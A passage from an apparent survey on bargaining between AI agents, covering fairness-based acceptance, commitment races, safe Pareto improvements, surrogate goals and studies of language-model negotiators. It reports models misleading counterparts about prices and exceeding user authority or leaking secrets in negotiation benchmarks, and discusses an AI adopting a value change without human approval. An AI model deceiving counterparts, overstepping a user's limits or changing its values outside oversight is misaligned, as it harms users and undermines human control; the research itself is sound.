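Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every fair set. These shared outcomes form a compact set, so at least one of them gives player 1 the highest payoff in the set. If several do, we can choose the best of those for player 2, and so on. The remaining outcome is efficient within the shared set.

The post's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and receive payoffs of 2q − p and 2p − q, respectively. If each player considers itself exploited whenever the other gets more, their fair sets overlap only where p = q. Full cooperation is the best of these outcomes for both players and gives each a payoff of 1.

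In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, so each claims 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for the other. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each player about 0.77, almost a quarter less than full cooperation would have given them. They still cooperate about 77% of the time despite their incompatible claims.

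The third example pairs a player that objects to being exploited with one that always cooperates and considers this fair. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates, from (1,1) to (2,−1), is then acceptable and efficient. The procedure picks one of these arbitrarily, so it does not protect a player whose fair set permits exploitation.

A bystander can cause a similar problem. *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* adds a third player to the first example who has no actions and whose payoff is minus the other two players' total. Anything that helps the first two hurts the third, so every outcome is efficient. The procedure may then select any outcome with p = q, including mutual defection.

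The asymmetric game also has more than one solution under this procedure. Suppose player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and player 2 accepts any outcome that gives player 1 at most 2. These sets meet the post's conditions, but the players cannot reach (2, 1) because they randomise separately in this model. The best outcomes acceptable to both range from (1.33, 1) to (2, 0.67). Player 1 prefers (2, 0.67) and player 2 prefers (1.33, 1), so they still have a bargaining problem, though a smaller one.

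### Choosing the fair point

Graded acceptance protects a greedy choice of fair point as well as a reasonable one. Suppose a share s of player 1's counterparts are sincere egalitarians and the rest are strategic agents that know its policy. If player 1 treats B as fair, it averages 4 − 3s. If it treats the coin as fair, it gets 3 from strategic agents and accepts S just under three quarters of the time, so it averages 3 − 1.5s.

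Calling B fair earns more when s is below two thirds. Above two thirds, yielding to everyone earns more than either. So a self-interested builder would never choose the fair coin in this example, even though it might be the most reasonable compromise. Player 2's builder has the same incentive to call S fair. If both builders follow their incentives, the players may end up with (2,1) or worse when they could have had (3,1.5).

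Yudkowsky argues that the descending lists discourage players from adopting a more self-favouring idea of fairness, because those who do fare worse against an opponent whose list is fixed. The table of penalties supports this, but the penalties are small. If the opponent adapts, players instead have an incentive to favour themselves. Graded acceptance can therefore protect a reasonable norm that builders already share or sincerely hold, but it gives them little reason to adopt one.

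### Knowing what the other side stands to gain

To set the right probability of accepting, the agent also has to know how much the demander would gain from unfair terms. In the example where the demander gains 10 from fair terms and 15 from unfair ones, suppose the unfair terms are actually worth 20 to it. If the agent accepts two thirds of the time, the demander averages 13.3 by insisting, which is more than the 10 it would gain from fair terms. Demanders therefore have a reason to understate how much they would gain. An agent that knows only that the figure lies between 15 and 20 can protect itself by accepting just under half the time, but it will then refuse more often than necessary if the figure is 15.

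The counterpart's alternatives matter just as much. Yudkowsky warns that selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter the buyer if the same offer is available next door. Suppose a buyer wants 100 paperclips and values them at 20 cents each. At a fair price of 15 cents, the buyer gains $5. If the buyer insists on paying 10 cents, a seller might agree to sell only 40, which would limit the buyer's gain to $4. But with three such sellers nearby, the buyer can get all 100 at 10 cents each and gain $10.

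Random refusal has the same weakness, which can stop it from deterring unfair demands at all. Suppose that after player 1 refuses S, player 2 can go to another agent and accept B. If player 1 accepts S with probability p, player 2 averages 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p by insisting on S first, which is more than the 1 it gets from B, however small p is. Player 2 is deterred only if it loses something by moving on. If finding another agent reduces player 2's payoff by 10%, player 1 can accept S at most 9% of the time, which is close to always refusing. Graded acceptance therefore works much better between two parties that have to deal with each other than in a crowded market.

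For the same reason, a refusal has to be final. If player 1 refuses S and then offers B again, player 2 has lost nothing by insisting on S. But once the random draw comes up "refuse", player 1 would gain 2 by breaking its rule and accepting S anyway. A counterpart that expects this will keep insisting, so player 1's builder needs a way to bind the agent to the result of the draw and let others check the odds.

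Graded acceptance is most wasteful when the counterpart would have made the same demand anyway. If player 1 refuses a sincere egalitarian half the time, it deters nobody in that encounter and each side loses about 1. But player 1 cannot safely make an exception for sincere egalitarians unless it can tell them from strategic agents.

### Does graded acceptance stop agents from racing to commit?

If the first agent to make a binding demand gets its way, both have a reason to commit quickly, and their commitments may clash. Defenders of graded acceptance argue that it removes this reason. Suppose player 2 binds itself to S before player 1 decides anything. Player 1 accepts with the same probability whichever of them moved first, so player 2 averages just under 1 and would have done better to accept B.

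DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that Yudkowsky's proposal is not enough to solve the problem. Like Alice and Bob, player 2 may commit blindly, binding itself to S because it expects player 1 to yield. If player 1 turns out to use graded acceptance, player 2 has made a mistake, but it can no longer change its demand.

In its 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either finds out. Suppose both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one AI had instead committed to graded acceptance with an equal split as its fair point, it would accept the other's demand for 60% just under five times in six. It would average about 33% of the resource,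 and the other just under 50%. The clash would be much less damaging, but only because one AI had chosen this policy before learning of the other's demand.

An AI that promised to drop its 60% demand after a clash could be exploited in the same way as Bob's flexible program, as the Center on Long-Term Risk also warns. Graded acceptance removes the reward for demanding more, but it deters only counterparts that know about it, and some may commit to a demand before they learn of it.

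One reply is that capable agents will reason alike, so each can expect the other to use graded acceptance too. DiGiovanni doubts that they will be similar enough. Two agents can share a theory of how to make decisions and still model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence. An agent's past behaviour may not settle the matter either, because it may come from negotiations with much lower stakes. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. But some AI systems may have values very different from ours and consider aggressive demands worth the risk.

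Suppose player 2 must choose between B and S without knowing whether player 1 always yields, never yields or uses graded acceptance. Player 2 gets 1 from B in every case. From S it gets 2 if player 1 always yields, nothing if player 1 never yields, and almost 1 if player 1 uses graded acceptance. Player 2 should therefore insist on S if it thinks player 1 is more likely to always yield than to never yield. The chance of graded acceptance counts only slightly against S, because S then gives player 2 almost as much as B.

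This creates a problem if builders replace inflexible agents with graded ones. Each builder gains, because its agent now gets something from sincere egalitarians. But fewer agents remain that never yield, so blind demands for S become less risky. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in the replies to the original post. If the penalty for a skewed idea of fairness is too small, even a few exploitable agents can make the skewed idea profitable.

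The remedy is to refuse more often. If a share f of player 1s always yield and player 2 cannot tell which kind it is facing, the others must accept S with a probability below (1/2 − f)/(1 − f) to make insisting unprofitable:

| Share of player 1s that always yield | Others may accept S at most | Others' average against an egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.75 |
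| 33% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.00 |

Agents that refuse give up some payoff to maintain this deterrence, while agents that always yield also benefit from it, so each builder would prefer that other builders' agents do the refusing. Once more than half of player 1s always yield, the demander gains by insisting on S even if all the other player 1s refuse it every time.

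## Renegotiating after incompatible demands

Graded acceptance deters only counterparts that know about it, so two agents that commit blindly can still make incompatible demands. Renegotiation keeps each agent's original demand and changes only what happens if the demands are incompatible.

Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the first formal account of the idea, for people who send representatives to play a game for them. If p is the pair of original strategies, U(p) the pair of payoffs it produces and f the change, then

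U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p,

and for at least one p, somebody does strictly better.

### Improving on breakdown without a shared idea of fairness

Suppose two parties would by default fight a war over a territory. They could instead agree to hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war. Both sides would then avoid the losses from fighting.

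A surrogate goal works in a similar way. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016. An agent that expects threats builds a successor that also cares about something its owner does not value, such as the fate of a worthless token. The successor gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would to threats against its owner's real interests. If threats against the token are also slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will prefer them. The threatener wins as many concessions as before, and the owner loses nothing when a threat is carried out.

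Neither arrangement requires the two sides to agree on what is fair. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, player 1 may think (4,1) is fair and player 2 may think (2,2) is, but both prefer (2,1) to the (0,0) they get by making incompatible demands. Player 1 can accept (2,1) in place of (0,0) while still believing that B was the right outcome, and it still gets 4 from any counterpart that accepts B.

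The players have to agree on which improvement to make. One party to the territorial dispute might accept only a lottery that matches the odds of victory, while the other accepts only one with even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it could bring back the disagreement that the lottery was meant to avoid.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that choose programs at the same time. Each program can read the other before it acts. Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants try to book a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

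| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different slots | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can fail to agree on a slot even though they can read each other's programs. Suppose player 1 believes there is a chance q that player 2's program gives in to "always Slot 1" but demands Slot 2 from every other program, and that otherwise player 2 always plays Slot 2. Player 1 then averages 3q by submitting "always Slot 1" and can get at most 1 with any other program, so it insists on Slot 1 whenever q is above one third. If player 2 has the matching belief about player 1, both insist and the principals don't meet.

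A renegotiation program has two parts. The default program is whatever the player would have submitted anyway. The renegotiation function, rn, takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players. The full program then runs as follows:

- Line 1: Read the counterpart's program and check whether it is a renegotiation program too.
- Line 2: If it is, work out the outcome that the two default programs would produce against each other.
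- Line 3: Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compare the results.
- Line 4: If the results are the same, play your part in the new outcome.
- Lines 5 and 6: If the results differ, play your part in the default outcome.
- Lines 7 and 8: If the counterpart's program is not a renegotiation program, run your default program against it.

Suppose player 1's default is "always Slot 1" and its renegotiation function turns every mismatch into a meeting at Slot 3. The result depends on what player 2 submits:

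| Player 2's program | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always Slot 2, no renegotiation | Line 1 fails, and player 1 plays Slot 1 | 0, 0 |
| Always Slot 2, turns a mismatch into Slot 3 | The functions agree at line 3 | 1, 1 |
| Always Slot 2, turns a mismatch into Slot 2 | The functions differ at line 3 | 0, 0 |
| Always Slot 1, turns a mismatch into Slot 3 | The defaults already agree | 3, 1 |

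Player 1 never does worse here than it would with "always Slot 1" alone, and in the second row it gets 1 instead of nothing.

### Why this is not the same as giving way

A program that lowers its demand after incompatible demands gives Alice a reason to include her clause, which demands more from programs of that kind. A renegotiation program also changes its behavior in that case, but line 2 protects it from this exploitation by comparing the two default programs with each other.

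Suppose Bob is player 1 in the asymmetric game, his default is B, and his renegotiation function replaces a clash with (2,1), using the lottery between B, S and breakdown. Alice would accept B if Bob never renegotiated, but she could try to exploit his willingness to renegotiate in two ways. She could add a clause to her default program that demands S if Bob renegotiates. Line 2 shows her default only Bob's default, which always plays B, so the clause is never triggered. Her default accepts B, and the result is (4,1). She could instead write a program that checks whether Bob renegotiates and then demands S, but this program would not have the required form. Bob's program would then stop at line 1 and play B without renegotiating, so she would get nothing.

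These are the payoffs, Bob's first:

| Alice's program | Bob always plays B | Bob lowers his demand after a clash | Bob renegotiates to (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Demands S only from programs that adjust | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Demands S from everyone | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Demands S from everyone, but renegotiates to (2,1) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Alice can get 2 if Bob's policy is to give way, but at most 1 if his policy is to renegotiate. The last row shows that renegotiating still has a weakness. Alice gets 1 whether she accepts B or demands S, so she can lower Bob's payoff by 2 without lowering her own.

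### When each player prefers to renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement makes every player at least as well off if all of them adopt it, but each player still has to want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium, which requires only that each player's program maximises that player's expected payoff given their beliefs about the others, which may be wrong.

Their result is that under one condition on those beliefs, a player can take any program it was going to submit, use it as the default of a renegotiation program, and expect to do at least as well. In symbols, for every counterpart program pⱼ that player i thinks possible,

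Uᵢ(renegotiating version of pᵢ, pⱼ) ≥ Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The proof checks three cases. If the counterpart does not renegotiate, player i runs its default, so nothing changes. If both renegotiate but their functions disagree, they play their defaults, so nothing changes. If the functions agree, the new outcome is by definition at least as good for both.

The condition is that renegotiation goes unpunished. When two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, the counterpart must treat the renegotiating version exactly as it would have treated the default:

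pⱼ(renegotiating version of pᵢ) = pⱼ(pᵢ)

The inequality also allows ties, so DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

### The lowest payoff in any efficient agreement

None of this settles which improvement the players will make. In the third row of the Scheduling Game example, player 2 wanted to turn a mismatch into its own favourite slot, and the renegotiation failed. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem by letting each program specify a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the default. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise, the default stands.

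A player that accepts a set of outcomes can settle for a modest improvement without giving up its chance of a better one. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could accept every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. If player 2 will accept anything, they meet at Slot 1 and player 1 gets 3. If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the best outcome in both sets is Slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players need not fight over the rule for picking from the overlap, because a player who dislikes the rule can narrow its own set until the rule has only one outcome left to pick. They compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language, where the players must make the same choice but have no reason to prefer any particular one.

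How far should each player be willing to go? The answer depends on the Pareto meet minimum, a pair of payoffs in which each player gets the least that it would get in any efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes,

uᵢ(minimum) = the smallest value of uᵢ(a) over all a in E

| | Efficient agreements | Player 1's lowest | Player 2's lowest | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
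| Scheduling Game | (3,1), (1,3) and lotteries between them | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Asymmetric game | (4,1), (2,2) and lotteries between them | 2 | 1 | 2, 1 |

In the Scheduling Game, this is the meeting at Slot 3. In the asymmetric game, it is (2,1), the same payoffs that limit what two clashing norms can earn. Armstrong's rule also gives (2,1) when each side names its favourite.

The main theorem says that players have no reason to hold out for a replacement that leaves anyone below this point. Suppose the players' programs form a subjective equilibrium in which somebody gets less than the minimum. Then each player can extend its set so that the new programs p′ satisfy

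U(p′) ≥ u(minimum)

and still form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs.

Each player adds outcomes to its set that raise the counterpart's payoff only to the counterpart's own minimum. In the asymmetric game, after incompatible demands lead to (0,0), player 1 adds the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself anything from 2 to 4. Player 2 adds those that give player 1 exactly 2 and itself anything from 1 to 2. The only outcome both players add is (2,1).

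Player 1 risks little by adding these outcomes. Player 2 could already have had 1 by accepting B, so it has no new reason to reject an offer in the hope of getting 1 after a clash. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes, and if it accepts one, player 1 does at least as well as before. The sets must also depend on the counterpart's program, because an outcome that helps player 1 after a clash with one counterpart could replace a better agreement with another.

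The value of the guarantee varies greatly between games. If two companies are dividing $100, the efficient deals include ones that give either company everything, so the minimum is zero for both. If a failed negotiation leaves them with nothing, the guarantee adds nothing. If failure would start a price war that costs each company $50, the guarantee saves each $50. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the extreme case of mutually assured destruction, where the guarantee rules out annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. Renegotiation is therefore more useful for limiting the damage from conflict than for rescuing ordinary deals.

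### Why the guarantee goes no further

The minimum is still inefficient. A fair coin flip would give the players (2,2) in the Scheduling Game and (3,1.5) in the asymmetric game, so a reader may ask why they don't agree to one after a clash.

Suppose player 1 considers adding the fair coin to its set in the asymmetric game. Some counterparts would have settled for (4,1) in the renegotiation, but once they can see that player 1 would accept the coin, they have a reason to refuse anything worse for them. If player 1 leaves the coin out, it gets 4 from the share y of counterparts that settle and 2 from the rest, an average of 2 + 2y. If it adds the coin and every counterpart then insists on it, player 1 gets 3, so leaving the coin out is better whenever y is above one half. If both players leave the coin out because they expect the other to settle, and neither does, they end up with (2,1).

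More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate any fixed number of times, using each result as the starting point for the next round. Even if every round makes both players strictly better off, they can end up barely above the minimum. Each may believe that the other will eventually offer almost everything, and so concede only tiny amounts in the meantime. For any margin Δ above zero, however small, there are beliefs under which

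U(p) ≤ u(minimum) + Δ

The proof shows that such beliefs are possible, but not that they are common. Two players that both include the fair coin in their sets will do better than the minimum, but the theorem gives neither a reason to include it.

### What the programs must be able to see

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs, and that each program can read the other's code exactly and check that it has the required form. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this setting idealised but suggest that some real arrangements come close to it, such as national climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

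Bob's program must establish both what Alice's program will do and what it would have done if he had not offered to renegotiate. Otherwise, Alice could demand more because of his offer and still collect the fallback. For agents that can't inspect each other in advance, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify only afterwards. They find that deciding whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings, though they give efficient algorithms for some cases.

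The players' choices must also be independent. If Alice can publish a program that always plays S, and can do so before Bob chooses his program, Bob's best reply is S and she gets 2 without renegotiating. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports unpublished results suggesting that the core argument holds without simultaneous choice. But DiGiovanni thinks this needs more careful checking, because moving first changes the players' incentives.

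### Will counterparts punish renegotiation?

The assumption that renegotiation goes unpunished seems harmless, because a program that ends up playing its default threatens nobody, and a counterpart has no apparent reason to treat it differently.

The Scheduling Game shows how it could happen by accident. Player 1 insisted on Slot 1 because it expected player 2 to give in to a program whose code is "always Slot 1". The renegotiating version has different code, so if player 2's program compares the text literally, it will no longer give in, and player 1 will get nothing instead of the 3 it expected. Suppose player 2 uses this yielding program with probability q and otherwise renegotiates from "always Slot 2" to Slot 3. Player 1 averages 3q with the plain program and 1 − q with the renegotiating one, so the plain program is better whenever q is above one quarter. Player 1 insisted on Slot 1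 because it believed q was above one third, and that belief is enough to make it reject renegotiation. The assumption rules this out by requiring player 2's program to respond to the default and ignore the renegotiation code around it.

Counterparts might also deliberately punish willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni notes that an agent worried about exploitation may avoid using detailed information about its counterpart and rely on a crude sign, such as whether the counterpart renegotiates at all. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against any counterpart willing to.

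Lukas Finnveden raised a more technical objection, which DiGiovanni accepts. The program behind the main theorem offers the Pareto meet minimum to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. Suppose Alice would have accepted the fair coin after a clash because she feared getting nothing. Once Bob's program guarantees her 1, she can hold out for S with much less risk. If she does, Bob gets 2 when he could have had 3. Bob could probably fix this by offering the minimum only to programs that would have been just as accommodating without the offer. Alice would then lose the guaranteed 1 by holding out, just as she disqualifies herself in the simpler version. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

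The Center on Long-Term Risk originally wrote in its summary that the result needed only "mild assumptions" about players' beliefs. The full version of the essay, revised on 4 July 2026, now calls those assumptions "arguably strong". The theorem has not changed, but if real agents often hold beliefs that it excludes, it is weaker evidence about what they would do.

### When a cheaper breakdown raises demands

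Even if no counterpart punishes renegotiation, agents may change their initial demands if they expect incompatible demands to be less damaging. Clippy rejected a less damaging form of conflict for this reason.

Suppose Alice must choose her demand blindly in the asymmetric game. She thinks that Bob will yield to S with probability y and otherwise insist on B. If a clash pays nothing, she should demand S only if y is above one half, as before. If a clash leads to (2,1), demanding S gives her

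2y + (1 − y) = 1 + y

which is more than the 1 she would get by accepting B, however unlikely Bob is to yield. The fallback removes her only reason for restraint. Bob's calculation is similar, because demanding B now gives him at least the 2 that he would get by accepting S.

Renegotiation could leave a whole population worse off. In the earlier contest between flexible and inflexible agents, one meeting in nine broke down in the mixed equilibrium, and the players averaged 8/3 and 4/3. If (2,1) replaces breakdown, being inflexible is at least as good as being flexible against every counterpart. If all builders then choose inflexible agents, every meeting ends at (2,1), and both sides get a quarter less than their earlier averages.

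A smaller rise in demands would leave the players better off. Suppose agreements average (3,1.5), and the share of meetings that end in a clash is d without the fallback and d′ with it. Player 1 averages 3 − 3d without the fallback and 3 − d′ with it, and player 2 averages half as much in each case. The fallback therefore helps both players as long as d′ is less than 3d.

DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two conditions to keep demands from rising. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the renegotiation scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not the counterpart joins, but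 would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out.

Alice does the same if she thinks Bob has a 30% chance of yielding. With the fallback, demanding S is worth 1.3 to her, so she commits to it. Her demand doesn't depend on whether Bob's program actually renegotiates, so she satisfies participation independence. But if she had known that he would not renegotiate, demanding S would have been worth only 0.6, and she would have accepted B. If Bob turns out not to renegotiate, both get nothing because she was counting on a fallback that did not exist.

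Participation independence is enough to make Bob willing to join. Alice has already fixed her demand, so he can only gain by renegotiating when their demands are incompatible. In the 2025 paper's setting, renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically, because the players choose independently and each program keeps its default demand. The paper's results are therefore consistent with the inflated demands described above. They show that Bob should renegotiate given his beliefs about Alice, but not that he and Alice are better off than they would have been if nobody had expected renegotiation.

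Foreknowledge independence would prevent the inflation, but it is harder to achieve, because a builder would have to set its agent's demands as if the fallback did not exist while knowing that it does. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider this condition important, though the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, and leaves open which condition counterparts would insist on.

Surrogate goals might make foreknowledge independence easier, provided the agent adopts the goal before anyone sets its demands. An agent that already cares about the token loses something if a threatener carries out its threat, so it has a reason to be careful about what it demands. A builder that sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will target a worthless token, doesn't have that reason.

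This makes the order of decisions important, because an early decision could accidentally rule out a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it could stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human is available to approve it. The developer could write a narrow exception for that case.

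The agenda includes testing whether current models make such mistakes, for instance by recommending irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run these tests. In April 2026, DiGiovanni's informal impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material.

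## How readily language-model negotiators concede, and what it costs them

Many AI negotiators are now language models, whose willingness to concede comes mostly from general training and a short prompt. Researchers usually test them on haggling over prices or trading goods. Few have tested how the models respond to a counterpart with a different idea of fairness, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about the trade-off between robustness and exploitability.

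### Conceding without getting anything back

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values the other colours at anything from 10 cents to $1. Players take turns proposing swaps and get three proposals each. After 216 people had played, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Bayesian agents played from the same starting positions. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to how much the other players might value each colour, updates these after every acceptance or refusal, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

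The language models made cautious proposals that left the others a good share, and they accepted most of the offers they received. The Bayesian agents asked for much more and were often refused, but groups of them still achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, the language models achieved up to 62% and people 59%.

High demands were less risky here than in the asymmetric game, because a player whose proposal failed could try again on its next turn. Qian and colleagues never put different kinds of players in the same group, so the results don't show what an accommodating language model would lose to a demanding Bayesian agent. Both language models date from May 2024 and are far behind current ones.

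In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that a model may concede too much for reasons other than misjudging what the other side wants. They had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

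When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average payoff rose and the seller's fell, even though the list should help whoever has it. For example, a seller that knows the buyer badly wants an extended warranty can offer one in return for a higher price. In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they then moved towards those priorities without reliably gaining on their own priorities.

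Cosentino and colleagues next required the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. This is discouraging for developers who hope to prompt models to concede conditionally. A program such as MiCRO is coded to stop conceding when its counterpart does, but a language model can state a plan to trade concessions and still bargain badly.

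### Warm agents and dominant agents

The largest study of language-model negotiators is *Advancing AI Negotiations*, from MIT (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents met in 180,098 negotiations, which included the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing the agent's own interests).

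Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones and earned more overall, but they earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got more out of each deal than submissive ones but reached an impasse more often. In price negotiations, they still claimed more value overall.

Warm agents close more deals but earn fewer points from each, which looks a lot like the trade-off between robustness and exploitability. For example, an agent that closes nine negotiations in ten and earns 50 points per deal averages 45 points per negotiation, while one that closes seven in ten and earns 60 averages 42. But warm agents may earn less per deal partly because they also reach agreement with difficult counterparts, where there is little to gain. Those deals would lower their average even if they gave up nothing in the others.

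Warmth is as much a matter of manner as of concessions. Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on how dominant an agent was. A builder may therefore be able to make an agent friendly without making it concede. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated.

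The tournament measured how well each agent did against the prompts other participants happened to write. It did not test whether counterparts would have demanded more from a warm agent if they had known how it would behave.

### Against a fixed counterpart

When two language models negotiate, a poor result may be the fault of either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced one side with a program whose pricing rule they controlled. They ran 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations. These are some of the results where a profitable deal was possible:

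| Model | Deals reached | Share of the gains per deal | Share of the gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |

Doubao's deal rate was about five percentage points higher than GLM-5.1's, but its share of the gains in each deal was 20 points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 closed nearly as many deals as Doubao while taking almost as much per deal as GLM-5.1. Better bargaining could therefore have recovered most of what Doubao gave up without causing more breakdowns.

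The counterpart's tone also affected how much the models earned. Zhang and colleagues generated its messages separately from its prices, so friendly or threatening words never changed the offer that came with them. In some versions the words reflected the counterpart's real stance, and in others they revealed little about it. All 13 models earned less when the words reflected that stance, by 1 to 6 percentage points of the gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much. Most models did worst against an adversarial counterpart that bargained hard and used pressuring language.

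SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test from Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, includes a harder set of tactics. Its scripted counterpart may open with a very low offer and concede slowly, or stonewall by claiming that its offer is final. Liu compared the study's 17 models with several simple programs. As before, 0 is the user's limit and 1 is the best achievable result, and failed talks count as 0:

| Agent | Deals reached | Average result |
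|---|---|---|
| Program that accepts the first offer | 100% | −1.48 |
| Program that never concedes | 3% | 0.02 |
| Careful program | 82% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model | 82% | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35% | −0.34 |

The program that accepted every first offer left users far worse off than no deal would have, while the program that refused to concede drove the counterpart away in 97% of negotiations. Gemma reached as many deals as the careful program but got less than half as much from them because it accepted worse terms. The smaller Qwen model reached few deals and often accepted terms below the user's limit.

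Liu's main measure is faithful success, in which the agent gets the right outcome without exceeding its authority, breaking the user's limit or revealing the user's secrets. The models averaged 38% against a cooperative counterpart, 30% against low offers and 29% against stonewalling. When an institution stonewalled, the agent could always appeal to a higher level, but the models did so only 56% of the time. False claims of urgency or a legal maximum made almost no difference by themselves.

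Liu also gave Qwen3.5-9B instructions meant to protect its user. The model committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and its faithful success fell by 7 points. Giving an agent that concedes too easily a general instruction to be careful can therefore make it fail to reach deals.

### Do models press an advantage?

An agent that concedes readily loses little if its counterparts don't take advantage of it. The earlier results from Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that many counterparts wouldn't, since models that knew the other side's limit got less than half of the gains. At least 97.5% of the talks ended in a deal for every model and every arrangement of information.

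The informed models tried to mislead their counterparts and still conceded, so honesty does not explain their restraint. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A separate model rated the informed agents' honesty at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

Under other rules, models do take nearly everything. Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller alternate messages, with the last message limited to accepting or rejecting, so the first player's offer is final when there are only two messages. In that two-message game, when both GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's exact values, the responding agents accepted almost nothing. Sellers took 97.3% of the gains on average when they moved first and 0.4% when they responded.

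Longer talks did not always help. In negotiations of up to six messages between copies of Grok 4.7, exact information raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But the balance score for the deals reached fell from 0.89 to 0.17, where 1 is an even split and 0.17 is roughly a 96–4 split. Grok 4.7's low overall score with exact information therefore came from lopsided agreements rather than failed talks. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, reached much more balanced deals with six messages than with two.

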